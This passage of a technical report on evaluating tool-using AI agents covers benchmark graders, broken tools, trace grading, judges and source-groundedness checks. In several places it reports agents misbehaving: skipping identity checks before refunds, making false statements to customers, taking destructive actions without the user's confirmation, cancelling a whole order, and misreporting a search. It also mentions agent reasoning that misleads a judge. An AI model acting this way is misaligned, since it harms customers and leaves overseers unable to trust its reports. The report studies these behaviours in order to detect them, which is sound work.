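| τ²-Bench retail | Database hash and assertions | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | Judge that looks for reference claims | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | Syntax trees and simulated state | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | Judge that applies generated criteria | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |
| All four | | 496 | 92 | 18.5% |

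BFCL's code checks disagreed with the experts more often than MCP-Atlas's judge did, so code was not consistently more accurate than a judge. The overall rate of 18.5% depends on how many runs came from each benchmark. Each benchmark's rate also describes only one agent and could differ for another. For example, a grader would have few chances to be wrong about a weak agent that failed nearly every task in an obvious way.

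There are also reasons to treat the experts' verdicts with some care. They spent a total of 89 hours on the review, or about 11 minutes per run, less than four minutes each if all three read every trace. Two of the four authors work for CoreThink AI, which develops agent technology, including the reasoning system in *On Generalization in Agentic Tool Calling* (2025). The audit also introduces the authors' own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, so they had an interest in finding fault with the existing ones.

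Vaghasiya and colleagues examined 50 multi-turn BFCL tasks, 25 of which the official checker had failed. The checker recorded 20 of those failures as state mismatches. In some, the agent had left out a required action. In others, the states differed only in punctuation or in a field unrelated to the request. The researchers don't report how many there were of each kind, so we can't tell how many of the 20 were errors by the checker.

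On τ²-Bench, eight of the 11 disagreements were false negatives and three were false positives. The audit describes one of each in detail.

In the false negative, called Task 7, a customer asked the agent to cancel two flight reservations and wanted to know the total cost of any other upcoming flights. Two reservations remained, at $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answered $708. It made all five expected calls and left the database in the expected state. The benchmark still failed the run because the final answer didn't contain "1628", a total that included reservations the customer had asked to cancel. More flexible text matching wouldn't have changed the result, because the answer key was wrong.

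The audit lists this case under τ²-Bench's retail tasks, although it concerns flights and the benchmark has a separate airline set. Either the label is a mistake or the retail sample includes some airline runs, in which case the 9.8% isn't purely a retail figure.

Other reviewers have found many wrong answer keys in this family of benchmarks. Princeton's *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks. It dropped the others because of problems such as answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy and requests that were impossible because they referred to past dates. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, also corrected tasks when it released the next version, τ³-Bench. According to EvalScope's documentation, it corrected more than 75 expected actions. Vaghasiya and colleagues don't say which version they ran, so these corrections may already cover some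 of their cases.

In the false positive, Task 10, a customer asked to return two orders. The agent never called the return tool and transferred the customer to a human. The run passed because the reference database was the same as the starting database and the agent had changed nothing. The experts judged that the agent had failed. The audit doesn't explain why the reference database was unchanged. If the shop's policy ruled out these returns, the transfer might have been acceptable and the experts might have been wrong.

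Whichever is right about Task 10, a grader that checks only the end state can pass an agent that did nothing. If a customer asks to return the lamp after 45 days, the correct end state is a refunds table with no new row. An agent that crashes on its first step also produces that state. According to *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026), an earlier checklist for agent benchmarks reported that τ-bench counted empty responses as successes. For tasks like the lamp return, the grader also has to check that the agent looked up the order and told the customer why it couldn't make the refund.

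Vaghasiya and colleagues also ran all 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same agent and settings. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. Both the agent's behaviour and the grading varied between runs. In each run, one model call writes new criteria for each task and another judges the trace against them, so the criteria for the same behaviour can be stricter in one run than in another. They attribute the whole 18.9-point spread to the evaluation in one passage of their audit, but acknowledge in the appendix that it combines variation in the agent, the criteria and the judge. To separate variation in the agent from variation in the grading, an evaluator would have to grade the same saved traces repeatedly.

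With only 95 tasks, much of this spread is expected by chance. If every task had an independent 69.4% chance of passing, the standard deviation of the pass rate would be about 4.7 points, or somewhat less if the tasks differ in difficulty.

### Tools that don't do what they report

All of these checks assume that the benchmark's own tools work. In September 2026, Bellibatlu and colleagues published a test of this assumption on four benchmarks. An agent knows a tool only from its description and the messages it returns, so they treated the description as a contract and checked the tool's code against it. For most tools, the procedure was as follows:

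1. A person or a model reads the description and writes preconditions, postconditions and frame conditions, with a reference to the text behind each one.
2. A program starts a fresh copy of the environment and saves its state.
3. The program calls the tool. Some calls satisfy the preconditions and others deliberately break them.
4. It saves the state again and tests each condition against the two saved states and the tool's reply.
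5. A person reads the code to confirm any violation.

τ²-Bench's telecom tasks include a tool called `refuel_data`, which adds mobile data to a phone line. Its description requires the line to be active. When the program called it on a suspended line, the tool added 40 GB, created a bill for $80 and reported success. The code that should have refused the request was there, but someone had disabled it.

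The audit covered 34 tools that are supposed to change something and found seven defects, at least one in each benchmark. These figures don't give a general failure rate, because Bellibatlu and colleagues already knew of defects in two of the benchmarks when they chose them, and they picked several of the other tools by hand. They report a rate only for AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents' security, where they later audited all 25 tools that change the environment. At least five didn't work as described. One confirms the end time of a car rental but never stores it. Another marks a calendar event as cancelled but leaves it in the calendar's listings, where it should no longer appear according to the tool's description.

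Five is a minimum, because the program misses most defects. Bellibatlu and colleagues planted faults in real tools, and the program found 11 of the 44 they could score. In nearly all the other cases, a condition covered the fault but none of the trial calls exposed it.

The most serious defect is in MedAgentBench, which tests agents on a simulated system of patient records. When an agent tries to write to a record, it receives a message that the request was "accepted and executed successfully", but no code carries out the write. The MedAgentBench paper describes this deliberate simplification, but nothing the agent reads mentions it. The grader relies on the same message and doesn't read the record back in any of the 150 tasks that require a write. The published success rates on these tasks range from 0% to 71.33% across 12 models. Although their name, "Action SR", suggests that an action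 took place, they measure whether the agent sent a correct request, which is a call check.

Comparing databases doesn't reveal a broken tool either. τ²-Bench's tool for cancelling flights never releases the seats. The benchmark produces its reference database by running the same tool, so the seats stay occupied in both databases and this error never causes a mismatch.

It is unclear how much such defects affect scores in practice. None of τ²-Bench's reference solutions triggers either of the two defects in its tools. To see what would happen if an agent did, Bellibatlu and colleagues took the 1,120 telecom tasks whose solutions call `refuel_data` and changed each solution so that the line was suspended during the call and restored afterwards. The benchmark gave all 1,120 changed solutions full marks. After they repaired the tool, all 1,120 failed because it no longer added the data the task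 required. Because they chose these paths to expose the problem, the experiment doesn't show how often a real agent would take one.

### Unnecessary, repeated and unconfirmed changes

Checking only the end state can also miss what an agent did on the way. Yao and colleagues acknowledged this for τ-bench, where an agent can pass after returning an item without first getting the customer confirmation that the shop's policy requires. BFCL's multi-turn checker similarly misses when an agent deletes a file and creates it again, because the final file is the same as before.

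Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-BENCH*, added rules for such behaviour to BFCL. They ran each of its 128 multi-turn functions in the benchmark's simulators and compared the state before and after. Of these functions, 79 only read and 49 change something. Two people and two models then decided which changes were destructive, meaning that they delete or overwrite data, reach other people, move money or act in the physical world. A function counted as destructive if any of the four said so, which gave 24. With these labels, a program can replay a recorded run and count the following:

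- destructive calls that the reference solution doesn't make
- writes that the agent repeats with the same arguments, when the repetition changes the state again
- reads that the agent repeats although nothing has changed in between
- destructive calls that the user didn't confirm

To pass the new test, a run must satisfy BFCL's checker and contain no unrequested destructive calls or duplicate writes. These are the results for four of the models on the benchmark's 200 basic conversations:

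| Model | BFCL score | Score with the new rules | Unrequested destructive calls | Reads beyond the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 77.0% | 62.5% | 48 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.5% | 69.0% | 17 | 459 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.0% | 54.5% | 24 | 423 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0% | 46.5% | 30 | 224 |

Llama-xLAM-2-8B loses its lead to Claude Sonnet 5.5, which made far more read calls than necessary but about a third as many unrequested destructive calls. The ranking hardly changed among the 11 open models in the study. Only two of the 13 models made more than four repeated writes, and one of them, Falcon3-7B, made 71. Repeated reads do no damage, but they use tokens because every step sends the conversation to the model again. Steps that contained only unnecessary calls used up to 28% of a model's input tokens.

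A call counts as "unrequested" here if it is absent from the reference, so this measure also has the problem of relying on a single reference list. If the reference moves a file and the agent copies it and then deletes the original, the deletion counts against the agent even though the result is the same. The counts also depend on which calls the annotators labeled destructive. Claude Haiku 5.5 made 201 unrequested destructive calls across all four categories of conversation under the final labels, but 70 under one annotator's labels. The models' ranking stayed almost the same under every set of labels.

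Testing whether agents ask for confirmation required changing BFCL, because its user is a fixed script that never answers questions. An agent that asks before deleting a file therefore usually fails the turn. Kovalenko and Redchych added a simulated user who answers by fixed rules. Claude Haiku 5.5's average score rose by 4.4 points, mainly because it could now ask for clarification. The models still very rarely asked for permission. Of the 712 conversations that required a destructive call, no model completed more than six with the user's confirmation for every such call.

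That result doesn't necessarily mean the models were careless, because BFCL's users state exactly what they want and the test includes no instruction to ask first. Someone who has just written "delete the draft" may be annoyed if the model asks whether they are sure. But acting without asking would break the rules of a shop that requires confirmation before every refund.

### State checks written by models

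Writing a good state check for every task takes skilled work, and developers who train agents on thousands of tasks would like models to do it. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, tested 19 models on this. Each model received a task's instructions and its environment and wrote a program to decide whether a run had succeeded. Yin and colleagues then applied the program to correct and incorrect runs that the model hadn't seen. They used 222 tasks and 4,993 test cases from six existing benchmarks. The averages across the 19 models were:

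| What the program checks | Tasks | Correct runs accepted | Incorrect runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 95 | 79.2% | 85.8% |
| State | 80 | 27.7% | 85.2% |
| Code changes | 47 | 40.2% | 90.6% |

The fairly high scores in the last column can be misleading, because a program that rejects every run would score 100% there, and many of the models' programs did reject every run. In the detailed records of nine models, programs that failed every test case for their task produced between 88% and 96% of all false rejections. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, but its state checks accepted only 31.0% of correct runs while rejecting 98.1% of incorrect ones.

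State is harder to check because the program has more to do. To check a call, it can compare the function's name and arguments with the request and the tool definitions. To check state, it usually has to read the record of a whole conversation, replay the agent's actions to find out what they changed, and decide which end states the task allows. A mistake at any of these stages can make it reject every run. Yin and colleagues traced several failures to particular mistakes:

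- On a banking task, the program contained a list of permitted tools, but the list left out a harmless query that the task allowed. It rejected all nine correct runs without examining what they had changed.
- On a retail task, the program identified office items with a list of keywords that didn't include headphones. It miscounted the items and again rejected all nine correct runs.
- On the same retail task, another model's program expected a tool to return structured data. The tool returned a plain customer number, so the program failed before it reached the order.

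The models could have found some of these mistakes by running their programs on a correct example, but they had only 20 executions in the environment per task. In one set of experiments with high reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra reached that limit on 30 of 32 τ²-Bench tasks before it wrote the first version of its check. The limit doesn't explain every missed mistake, since some models ran successful tests that used only the kind of solution their program already allowed. The three groups of tasks also come from different benchmarks, so the gap between 79.2% and 27.7% reflects more than the difference between calls and state.

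People make similar mistakes when they write these programs. Yin and colleagues discarded 45 of their initial 267 tasks because of faults in the original benchmarks. In 35 of those 45, the official check counted skipped tests as passes.

They recommend testing every check first on a complete correct run, then on other correct runs that differ in ways the task allows, but they haven't measured how much this helps. In the lamp example, the first test would be the five-line run from the start of this report. The second could be a run in which the agent looks up the order twice and gives a different reason for the refund. If the check rejects either run, its author needs to fix it before using it to grade an agent.

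## Whether the agent's path was sound

Suppose the agent in the lamp task skips the identity check but does everything else correctly, and the person asking for the refund did buy the lamp. Every state check passes, but the agent would have given the refund to anyone who knew the order number.

Only the trace contains evidence of the missing step. According to OpenAI's *Trace grading*, a page of its developer documentation, trace grading means assigning structured scores or labels to a trace to assess the agent's correctness, quality or adherence to expectations. This definition covers at least three questions about the lamp run:

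- **Did the agent break a rule?** Yes, because the shop's instructions require an identity check.
- **Was each step justified by what the agent knew at the time?** The refund was not. Nothing in the trace up to that point showed who was asking, and the agent could not have known that the person would turn out to be the buyer.
- **Where did the run first go wrong?** This depends on how the shop words its rule. If an agent may not open an order before checking the customer's identity, the run went wrong at `get_order`. If the rule covers only refunds, it went wrong at `issue_refund`.

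Whether a step follows the rules is a separate question from whether the agent had enough information to justify it. For example, τ²-Bench's airline instructions forbid writing to the customer in the same message as a tool call, and an agent may break that rule even when it has all the information it needs. An agent that refunds $80 without looking up the price has no basis for the amount, even if it guesses correctly and the shop has no rule about price lookups.

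### The argument for grading the path

The argument has three premises:

1. Runs with the same result can carry different risks.
2. The trace shows the difference.
3. A grader can read the trace reliably enough to tell a bad path from a good one.

The lamp run illustrates the difference in risk, but it doesn't show how common such runs are. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, estimated this for τ-bench. They ran three models four times on each airline and retail task, and had GPT-5 read every trace together with the policy and the expected solution. To keep its pass, a run had to meet six further conditions. The agent's actions had to comply with the policy, and its statements about the policy, the data and its own actions had to be accurate. It also had to respect the customer's stated wishes and answer every question.

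| Agent | Retail, τ-bench score | Retail, with the six conditions | Airline, τ-bench score | Airline, with the six conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the passes, depending on the model and domain, included at least one violation. On retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 scored higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking under the original scoring but lower under the stricter scoring. GPT-5's pass^4 on retail tasks fell from 58% to 24% under the stricter scoring.

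In the airline runs, however, only 24% to 35% of the violations, depending on the model, were actions that broke policy, like the skipped identity check. Many of the others were false statements to the customer, such as invented flight details or a wrong refund total. A grader could find many of those by comparing the agent's messages with the policy and the database, without examining the agent's path. The 27% to 78% figure is therefore good evidence that τ-bench's checks miss a lot, but weaker evidence for grading the path.

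Anthropic advises developers that it is often better to grade an agent's output than its path. In its experience, tests that require specific tool calls in a specific order are too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't anticipate. This is a reason to doubt that a grader can reliably tell a bad path from a good one by comparing the run with a fixed sequence. Runs with equal results can still carry different risks, and Anthropic's own sample grader for a refund agent requires a `verify_identity` call, alongside checks on the final state and a limit of ten turns.

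Anthropic's advice assumes that whatever matters about a run will show in what the agent produced. Supporters of path grading dispute this, and the skipped identity check is a clear counterexample. The two sides therefore disagree little about steps that the instructions require. They differ more over choices the instructions leave open, such as the order of two lookups. Anthropic's advice seems right for those choices if the grade is a pass or a fail, though a developer may still want to count wasted calls because they cost money.

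Grading results doesn't remove the problem of unexpected solutions either. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in τ²-Bench that Claude Opus 4.5 failed after finding a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic considers the model's solution better for the customer than the expected one. The airline might not want that solution accepted, so a grader would need to know whose interests the test was meant to protect.

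### Rules in code

The identity rule in the lamp example is easy to check in code, but someone has to write a check for each one, and a company's instructions may contain dozens of rules.

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) uses a language model to do this. Its tool, AgentPex, extracts only the rules stated explicitly in the agent's instructions and tool descriptions. For τ²-Bench's airline agent, it found 68 rules about the agent's replies and 36 about the order and combination of steps. It also lists pairs of tool calls in which the second must not come straight after the first, with a reason for each. A program can check these pairs easily, but they would not expose the skipped identity check in the bad lamp run, because `issue_refund` comes straight after `read_policy` in the good run too. To tell the two runs apart, a rule has to cover earlier calls.

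AgentPex gives the extracted rules to judge models, which compare them with the trace. Sharma and colleagues applied it to 424 τ²-Bench traces from three models and found violations in runs with perfect scores. In one, a customer with seven flight reservations asked the agent to cancel two that conflicted with others. The agent cancelled the right two and scored full marks on τ²-Bench but 85 out of 100 on AgentPex. It lost marks for four subjective or overly polite remarks, for four messages that combined text with a tool call, and for not looking up the reservations again after cancelling them.

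These faults are much less serious than refunding a stranger's order. Whether the missing second lookup is a fault is also debatable, because the requirement came from a plan that a model predicted for the task. Tool calls do sometimes fail without an error, so looking again is sensible, but comparing a run with a predicted plan has the same weakness as comparing it with any other single reference path. A count of violations is hard to interpret unless the grader ranks them by severity.

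### Judges with a rubric

Many rules are too loosely worded for code. A program can't easily decide whether the agent explained a refund policy accurately or understood what the customer wanted, so evaluators give these questions to a judge. Anthropic recommends a separate judge for each criterion instead of one judge for everything. It also warns that vague criteria produce inconsistent verdicts, and suggests testing a task by whether two experts would independently agree on the result. For the lamp, an evaluator might tighten the criteria like this:

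| Vague criterion | Criterion a judge can check |
|---|---|
| The agent followed procedure | Before the refund, an identity check returned a match for the owner of the order |
| The agent was careful with money | The refund equals a price that appears in an earlier tool result |
| The agent communicated well | The arrival date in the final answer agrees with the returns policy |

Anthropic also advises giving the judge an option such as "Unknown" for when it lacks information. If the harness cut off the result of `verify_identity` to save space, for example, a judge that must answer yes or no can only guess. Counting unknowns as passes would hide problems, so it is safer to send them to a person. Many unknowns on one criterion suggest that the trace is missing something the judge needs.

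*Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that an agent's written reasoning can mislead a judge. This is a good reason to base criteria on tool calls and their results, as in the table.

Anthropic also advises comparing the judge's verdicts closely with those of human experts, and reducing human review to occasional checks only once the two agree. In one such comparison, Cao and colleagues checked 150 randomly chosen assessments by their GPT-5 judge and confirmed 134 (89.3%). They also read all 131 airline runs that τ-bench had passed and the judge had rejected, and found that 93.8% to 95.2% of these rejections were correct, depending on the agent. Some of the judge's errors came from wording. For example, it treated "forfeited" and "non-refundable" as different things. While reading these runs, they also found faults in the benchmark itself.

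The judge had rejected all 131 of those runs, so they can't show how many violations it missed. That judge, GPT-5, was also one of the three agents. If it was lenient towards its own runs, it would have missed violations in them, and this check could not have found those.

Combining many criteria into one verdict increases the chance of rejecting a sound run. A run had to pass all six conditions, so one mistaken objection was enough to fail it. If a judge wrongly objected on each condition in 2% of sound runs, and these errors were independent, it would reject about 11% of sound runs (1 − 0.98⁶). Cao and colleagues acknowledge the related weakness that their rule treats every violation as equally disqualifying.

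OpenAI built a tool for this into its developer platform. A developer opens a logged trace in the dashboard, creates a grader with the chosen criteria and runs it. A "Grade all" button leads to the evaluation dashboard, where the developer can edit the criteria and apply them to many traces, with options such as model, date range and tool calls. The evaluation dashboard is part of OpenAI's Evals product, which the company is retiring. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced this on 3 June 2026 and scheduled the dashboard and its programming interface to shut down on 30 November. In its migration guide, OpenAI (2026) recommends Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool, and tells developers to validate any judge they recreate there before relying on it.

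### Scoring a path without a reference path

To find unjustified steps, a grader has to know what the agent knew at each point. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, built a method called TRACE around a record of exactly this, which they call the evidence bank. After each tool call, TRACE adds the tool's name, its input and its result to the bank. A judge model then uses the bank to produce three scores, with no reference path:

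- **Efficiency.** Once the agent has reached a correct answer, the judge picks out the smallest set of entries from which the answer follows. The score is the size of that set divided by the size of the whole bank.
- **Hallucination.** At each step, the judge decides whether the agent's written reasoning follows from the evidence collected before it. The score is the share of steps where it does not.
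- **Adaptivity.** After a tool fails, the judge decides whether the agent recognised the failure and tried a sensible alternative.

To test TRACE, Kim and colleagues needed runs with known flaws. They started with correct solutions from GTA, a benchmark of questions about images and other files that require tools, and had GPT-4o insert unnecessary steps, false reasoning and failed tool calls. Three models then checked the results, and only runs that all three accepted went into the final set of 761. A person who reviewed samples of the models' checks agreed with 98.79% of them. This table gives the percentage of correct labels, first for a judge that read the plain trace and then for the same judge with TRACE:

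| Judge model | Efficiency | Hallucination | Adaptivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.1 → 94.6 | 89.7 → 95.2 | 98.8 → 99.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.5 → 94.2 | 94.4 → 95.4 | 98.0 → 97.0 |
| o3-mini | 90.2 → 94.1 | 94.7 → 94.7 | 96.6 → 96.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.7 → 70.5 | 89.6 → 93.8 | 79.0 → 85.3 |

The evidence bank helped every judge find wasted steps, but did little for the larger models on adaptivity. On a second set of runs, from a different benchmark, it made almost no difference to the larger models' efficiency labels. The high percentages may also overstate how well the judges find flaws, because efficiency and hallucination accuracy count every step, and most steps may be sound. If one step in five is flawed, a judge that marks every step as sound still scores 80%. The three-model filter probably also removed the flaws that models find hardest to recognise, and flaws that agents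 produce themselves may be subtler than those GPT-4o wrote on request.

One experiment by Kim and colleagues bears on Anthropic's objection. It used efficient runs that solved the same task with the same calls in different orders, so an ideal grader would give every run 100. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, TRACE averaged 98.7, with a standard deviation of 1.3. PIPA, an earlier method that scores whether each state of the run is consistent with the previous one, averaged 77.3, with a standard deviation of 10.0. A grader can therefore accept calls in an unexpected order, but the experiment didn't include the harder case of runs that solved a task with different tools.

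TRACE also gave some support to the premise that agents with similar results can behave differently. GPT-4.1, o3-mini and Qwen2.5-72B all had an overall accuracy between 52.0% and 52.8% on GTA. Kim and colleagues then added fake tools that had names close to those of real ones and always returned a message that they were unavailable. GPT-4.1 recovered from this 81% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B 80%, but o3-mini only 62.5%. The differences in efficiency are much less convincing, because the three agents' average scores varied less (0.933 to 0.944) than the four judges' scores for GPT-4.1 alone (0.896 to 0.966).

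TRACE's efficiency score would probably favour the wrong run in the lamp example. The good run's bank has four entries: the identity match, the order, the policy and the refund. The final answer, about how much money will arrive and when, doesn't depend on the identity match. If the judge keeps the other three entries, the good run scores 3/4 = 0.75 and the run without the identity check scores 3/3 = 1. Kim and colleagues designed TRACE for questions where tools mainly gather information, so it counts a call the answer doesn't need as waste. The hallucination score could catch the bad run, but only if the agent wrote something like "the customer is verified" before the refund. That score also counts reasoning based on the model's own knowledge as hallucination, even if the knowledge is correct.

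### Replacing the judge with tests

If an evaluator can specify in advance what evidence a run needs, a program can check for it without a judge. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) does this for agents that search a company's records. The evaluator writes a "contract" that specifies which places the agent must search, which documents the person it is helping may see, and which documents existed at the time in question. A program then checks the agent's recorded searches and document requests against the contract. The contract doesn't prescribe an order of steps, so the agent can take any route that satisfies it.

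GroundEval has three kinds of question. Some test whether the agent looked in the right places before concluding that something didn't happen. Others test whether a particular employee could have known a fact on a given date, or whether one event caused another. Each run gets an answer score A and a path score T, which combine as follows:

combined score = (a × A + t × T) × (1 − v)²

Here a and t are weights that add up to 1, and v is the rate at which the agent's tool calls break a limit on access or time. For questions about whether something is absent, a is 0.3 and t is 0.7. An agent with a violation rate of 50% keeps a quarter of its score.

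In Flynt's main example, an agent was asked whether anyone had created a page involving a particular employee on a given day. The agent said no and gave a plausible account of its search. The page existed, but the trace showed that the agent had never opened it. GroundEval scored the answer 0 and the path 0.273, for a combined score of 0.191. Two judge models, Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, scored the same response 0.9 and 0.85.

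This shows that a fluent answer can fool a judge, but not that code checks traces better than a judge does. The judges saw only the question and the agent's response, so they could not tell which pages the agent had opened. The answer was also wrong, and any grader with an answer key would have rejected it. A fairer comparison would also give the judges the trace and the contract.

The wider test is small, with 96 questions about a simulated company with 72 people and about 22,500 events, and one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as the agent. Flynt doesn't compare GroundEval's scores with human verdicts on the same runs. Oddly, the agent did better without search tools on questions about absence and causes. Its average answer score on questions about absence was 0.359 with the tools and 0.487 without them, and on questions about causes it was 0.063 with them and 0.220 without. The search results may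 have misled the agent, or the questions and their scoring may reward a good guess. A person reading a sample of the runs could probably tell which.

Like other code graders, GroundEval always gives the same trace the same score, but its contract can still be wrong. GroundEval drafts the contract from an observed run, and a person then corrects it. Flynt acknowledges that the draft will omit any check the agent didn't make in that run. If the observed run were the lamp refund without an identity check, the draft would not require that check, and every later run that skipped it would pass unless the reviewer noticed the omission.

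### Finding the mistake in a long trace

A developer who wants to repair an agent needs to know where a run went wrong. Error messages are a poor guide, because agents recover from many errors and some of the worst mistakes don't cause any. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from τ-bench's retail tasks. A customer wanted to cancel one item, a garden hose, from an order that the shop could only cancel as a whole. The agent told the customer this was possible, then cancelled the whole order. The cancellation tool worked as designed, so it returned no error message.

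Their tool, LiteTrajEval, makes a long trace short enough for a single call to a judge. It works in five stages:

1. Before any grading, a model studies the outputs of past runs and writes rules for recognising warnings and errors.
2. For each new run, a program applies these rules and marks the suspicious steps.
3. It shortens long tool results and replaces repeated text with a reference to the first copy.
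4. If the trace is still over 50,000 characters, it cuts ordinary steps first and steps with errors last.
5. One judge reads the result, scores it against a rubric and lists the steps where the run may have failed.

Phan and colleagues tested it on 73 failed runs in which people had marked the mistakes. Forty-four came from Magentic-One or similar systems, in which several agents cooperate, and 29 came from retail tasks in the style of τ-bench. They compared it with AgentRx, which makes several model calls per trace, and used GPT-5-mini as the judge in both. They also tested the error rules without a judge.

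| | AgentRx | LiteTrajEval | Error rules alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs flagged, Magentic-One | 43 of 44 | 43 of 44 | 25 of 44 |
| Failed runs flagged, retail | 25 of 29 | 26 of 29 | 9 of 29 |
| Marked mistakes found within three steps, Magentic-One | 35 of 77 | 64 of 77 | 22 of 46 |
| Marked mistakes found within three steps, retail | 16 of 27 | 23 of 28 | 6 of 11 |
| Total cost | $2.46 | $0.42 | |
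| Total time | 4.4 hours | 31 minutes | |

The totals differ because the lower half of the comparison counts only mistakes in runs that the method had flagged. Error rules alone flagged 56.8% of the Magentic-One runs and 31.0% of the retail runs. These results apply to rules that look for signs of trouble in a tool's output, and provide little evidence about rules that encode a company's policy, such as the one for the lamp's identity check.

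LiteTrajEval's large savings in cost and time are easy to believe because it makes one call where AgentRx makes several. Its advantage in finding mistakes is harder to judge. A grader gets credit if any step it lists is near a marked mistake, and there is no penalty for listing more steps, so a longer list has a better chance of earning credit. In the garden hose example, LiteTrajEval listed three steps and AgentRx listed one, a message that broke the rule against combining text with a tool call. All 73 runs in the test had failed, so it can't show how often LiteTrajEval would report mistakes in a sound run.

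Using one call for the whole rubric also conflicts with Anthropic's advice to give each criterion its own judge. Phan and colleagues don't compare the two approaches. For a company with hundreds of long runs a day, like the one where they have deployed the tool, a cheap first reading of every trace may be more useful than a careful reading of a few. Single-criterion judges or people could then review the runs that LiteTrajEval flags.

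### Judges that can look things up

All the judges described so far work from the material they are given, so they can't detect a refund that a tool reported but never made. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing group of judges that gather their own evidence before deciding. Such a judge might open the files an agent wrote, query a database or run a step again. The survey also includes judges that examine each other's findings, but not systems that only ask several models for an overall score and count the votes.

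*Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-Driven Annotation and Evaluation* (2025) names DevAI as the first work to apply the idea to coding agents. DevAI's judge focused on whether the agent's program ran and produced output in the right format. Later evidence suggests that access to the environment helps. In *AJ-Bench* (2026), judges with tools had F1 scores 0.13 higher on average than judges that worked from a fixed text. You et al. found less consistent gains when they compared five of these judges on three benchmarks, but those benchmarks mostly test which of two answers people prefer, a task that may give judges little to look up.

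Access to the environment is most useful for finding out what happened, but it can mislead a judge about whether a step was justified. In the lamp run without an identity check, a judge could search the customer database, find that the person asking was the buyer, and conclude that the refund was fine. The agent didn't have that information when it issued the refund. To grade that decision, the judge should see only what was in the trace up to that point.

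The evaluator also has to limit what the judge can do. A judge that tests `issue_refund` by running it again on the shop's real system would refund the customer twice, so the judge needs read-only access or its own copy of the environment.

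## Whether the answer is supported by the sources

An agent can follow every rule and still give an answer that its evidence doesn't support. In the lamp task, the agent would make this mistake by promising that the money will arrive tomorrow. Research agents have many more chances to make it, because they read dozens of web pages and write long reports. Most facts in those reports should have a citation, usually a link to the page the fact came from.

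### Support, truth and relevance

A claim is grounded if the material the agent retrieved supports it, whether or not the claim is true. Suppose the manager of the lamp shop asks an agent how other shops handle returns and wants a source for every fact. The report includes these three claims:

| Claim | Cited page | Is the claim true? | Does the page support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU law lets online shoppers cancel most purchases within 14 days | A rival's returns page, which doesn't mention the law | Yes | No |
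| The rival accepts returns for 60 days | The rival's returns page, which still gives an old limit of 60 days although the limit is now 30 | No | Yes |
| Customers return 8% of lamps | An article about lamp returns that contains no percentage | Unknown | No |

Each of the three claims cites a working link to a page about returns. A grader that checked only whether the links work and the pages are relevant would pass all three.

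*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines grounding as a relation between an answer, its citations and the pages the agent retrieved. The same sentence can therefore be grounded in one run and not in another. If the agent had also read an official page about EU consumer law, the first claim would be grounded, and the only fault would be that the link goes to the wrong page.

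A grader can check groundedness against the text the agent had, but it has to do its own research to check whether a claim is true. The verifier in *DeepFact* (2026) is an agent that searches the web for documents about each claim, summarises them, then asks follow-up questions about details the summaries left out. Such a verifier could find the rival's new 30-day limit, which isn't in the agent's source. But this takes far more work than reading one page, and the verifier may find the same outdated page.

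### The check, step by step

A groundedness check usually has six steps, each of which can add errors:

1. The grader splits the answer into claims. "The rival accepts returns for 60 days and pays the postage" contains two claims, and a page may support only one. Splitting can also remove context. For example, "It doesn't apply to sale items" means nothing by itself. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, therefore instruct their splitting model to resolve pronouns and to keep negations, quantities and expressions of doubt. DeepFact's verifier reads the whole report for context.
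2. It decides which claims need support. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, have a judge answer yes for a concrete fact, number, comparison or attribution, and no for a transition or a summary of claims that already have citations. A judge that exempts too much lets unsupported claims through, and one that exempts too little penalises harmless linking sentences.
3. It pairs each claim with its citations. A link at the end of a paragraph may belong to the last sentence or to all of them. If the grader guesses wrong, it tests a claim against a page the agent never offered as evidence for it.
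4. It obtains the text of the source. The page may have changed since the agent read it, may block automated visitors, or may load only in part.
5. It runs an entailment test, which asks whether that text, taken alone, supports the claim. A judge may accept a claim because it already knows the claim is true, or miss a figure in a long table.
6. It combines the verdicts into a score. The result depends on what the grader counts and on how it weights long and short reports.

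These errors accumulate. Suppose every claim in a report is fully supported, but splitting garbles 3% of the claims, pairing assigns 5% to the wrong page, 5% of the pages don't load, and the judge wrongly rejects 4% of the remaining claims. If each error makes a claim fail, the report scores 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.96, or about 84%.

The rules for partial support also differ. Suppose a report states that a shop accepts returns for 30 days, refunds the original card and pays the postage, and the cited page confirms all but the postage. If the splitter leaves this as one claim, the judge instructions of Amani and colleagues favour "neutral", which counts as no support. Zhu and colleagues would give it half a point because the page supports more than half of the claim.

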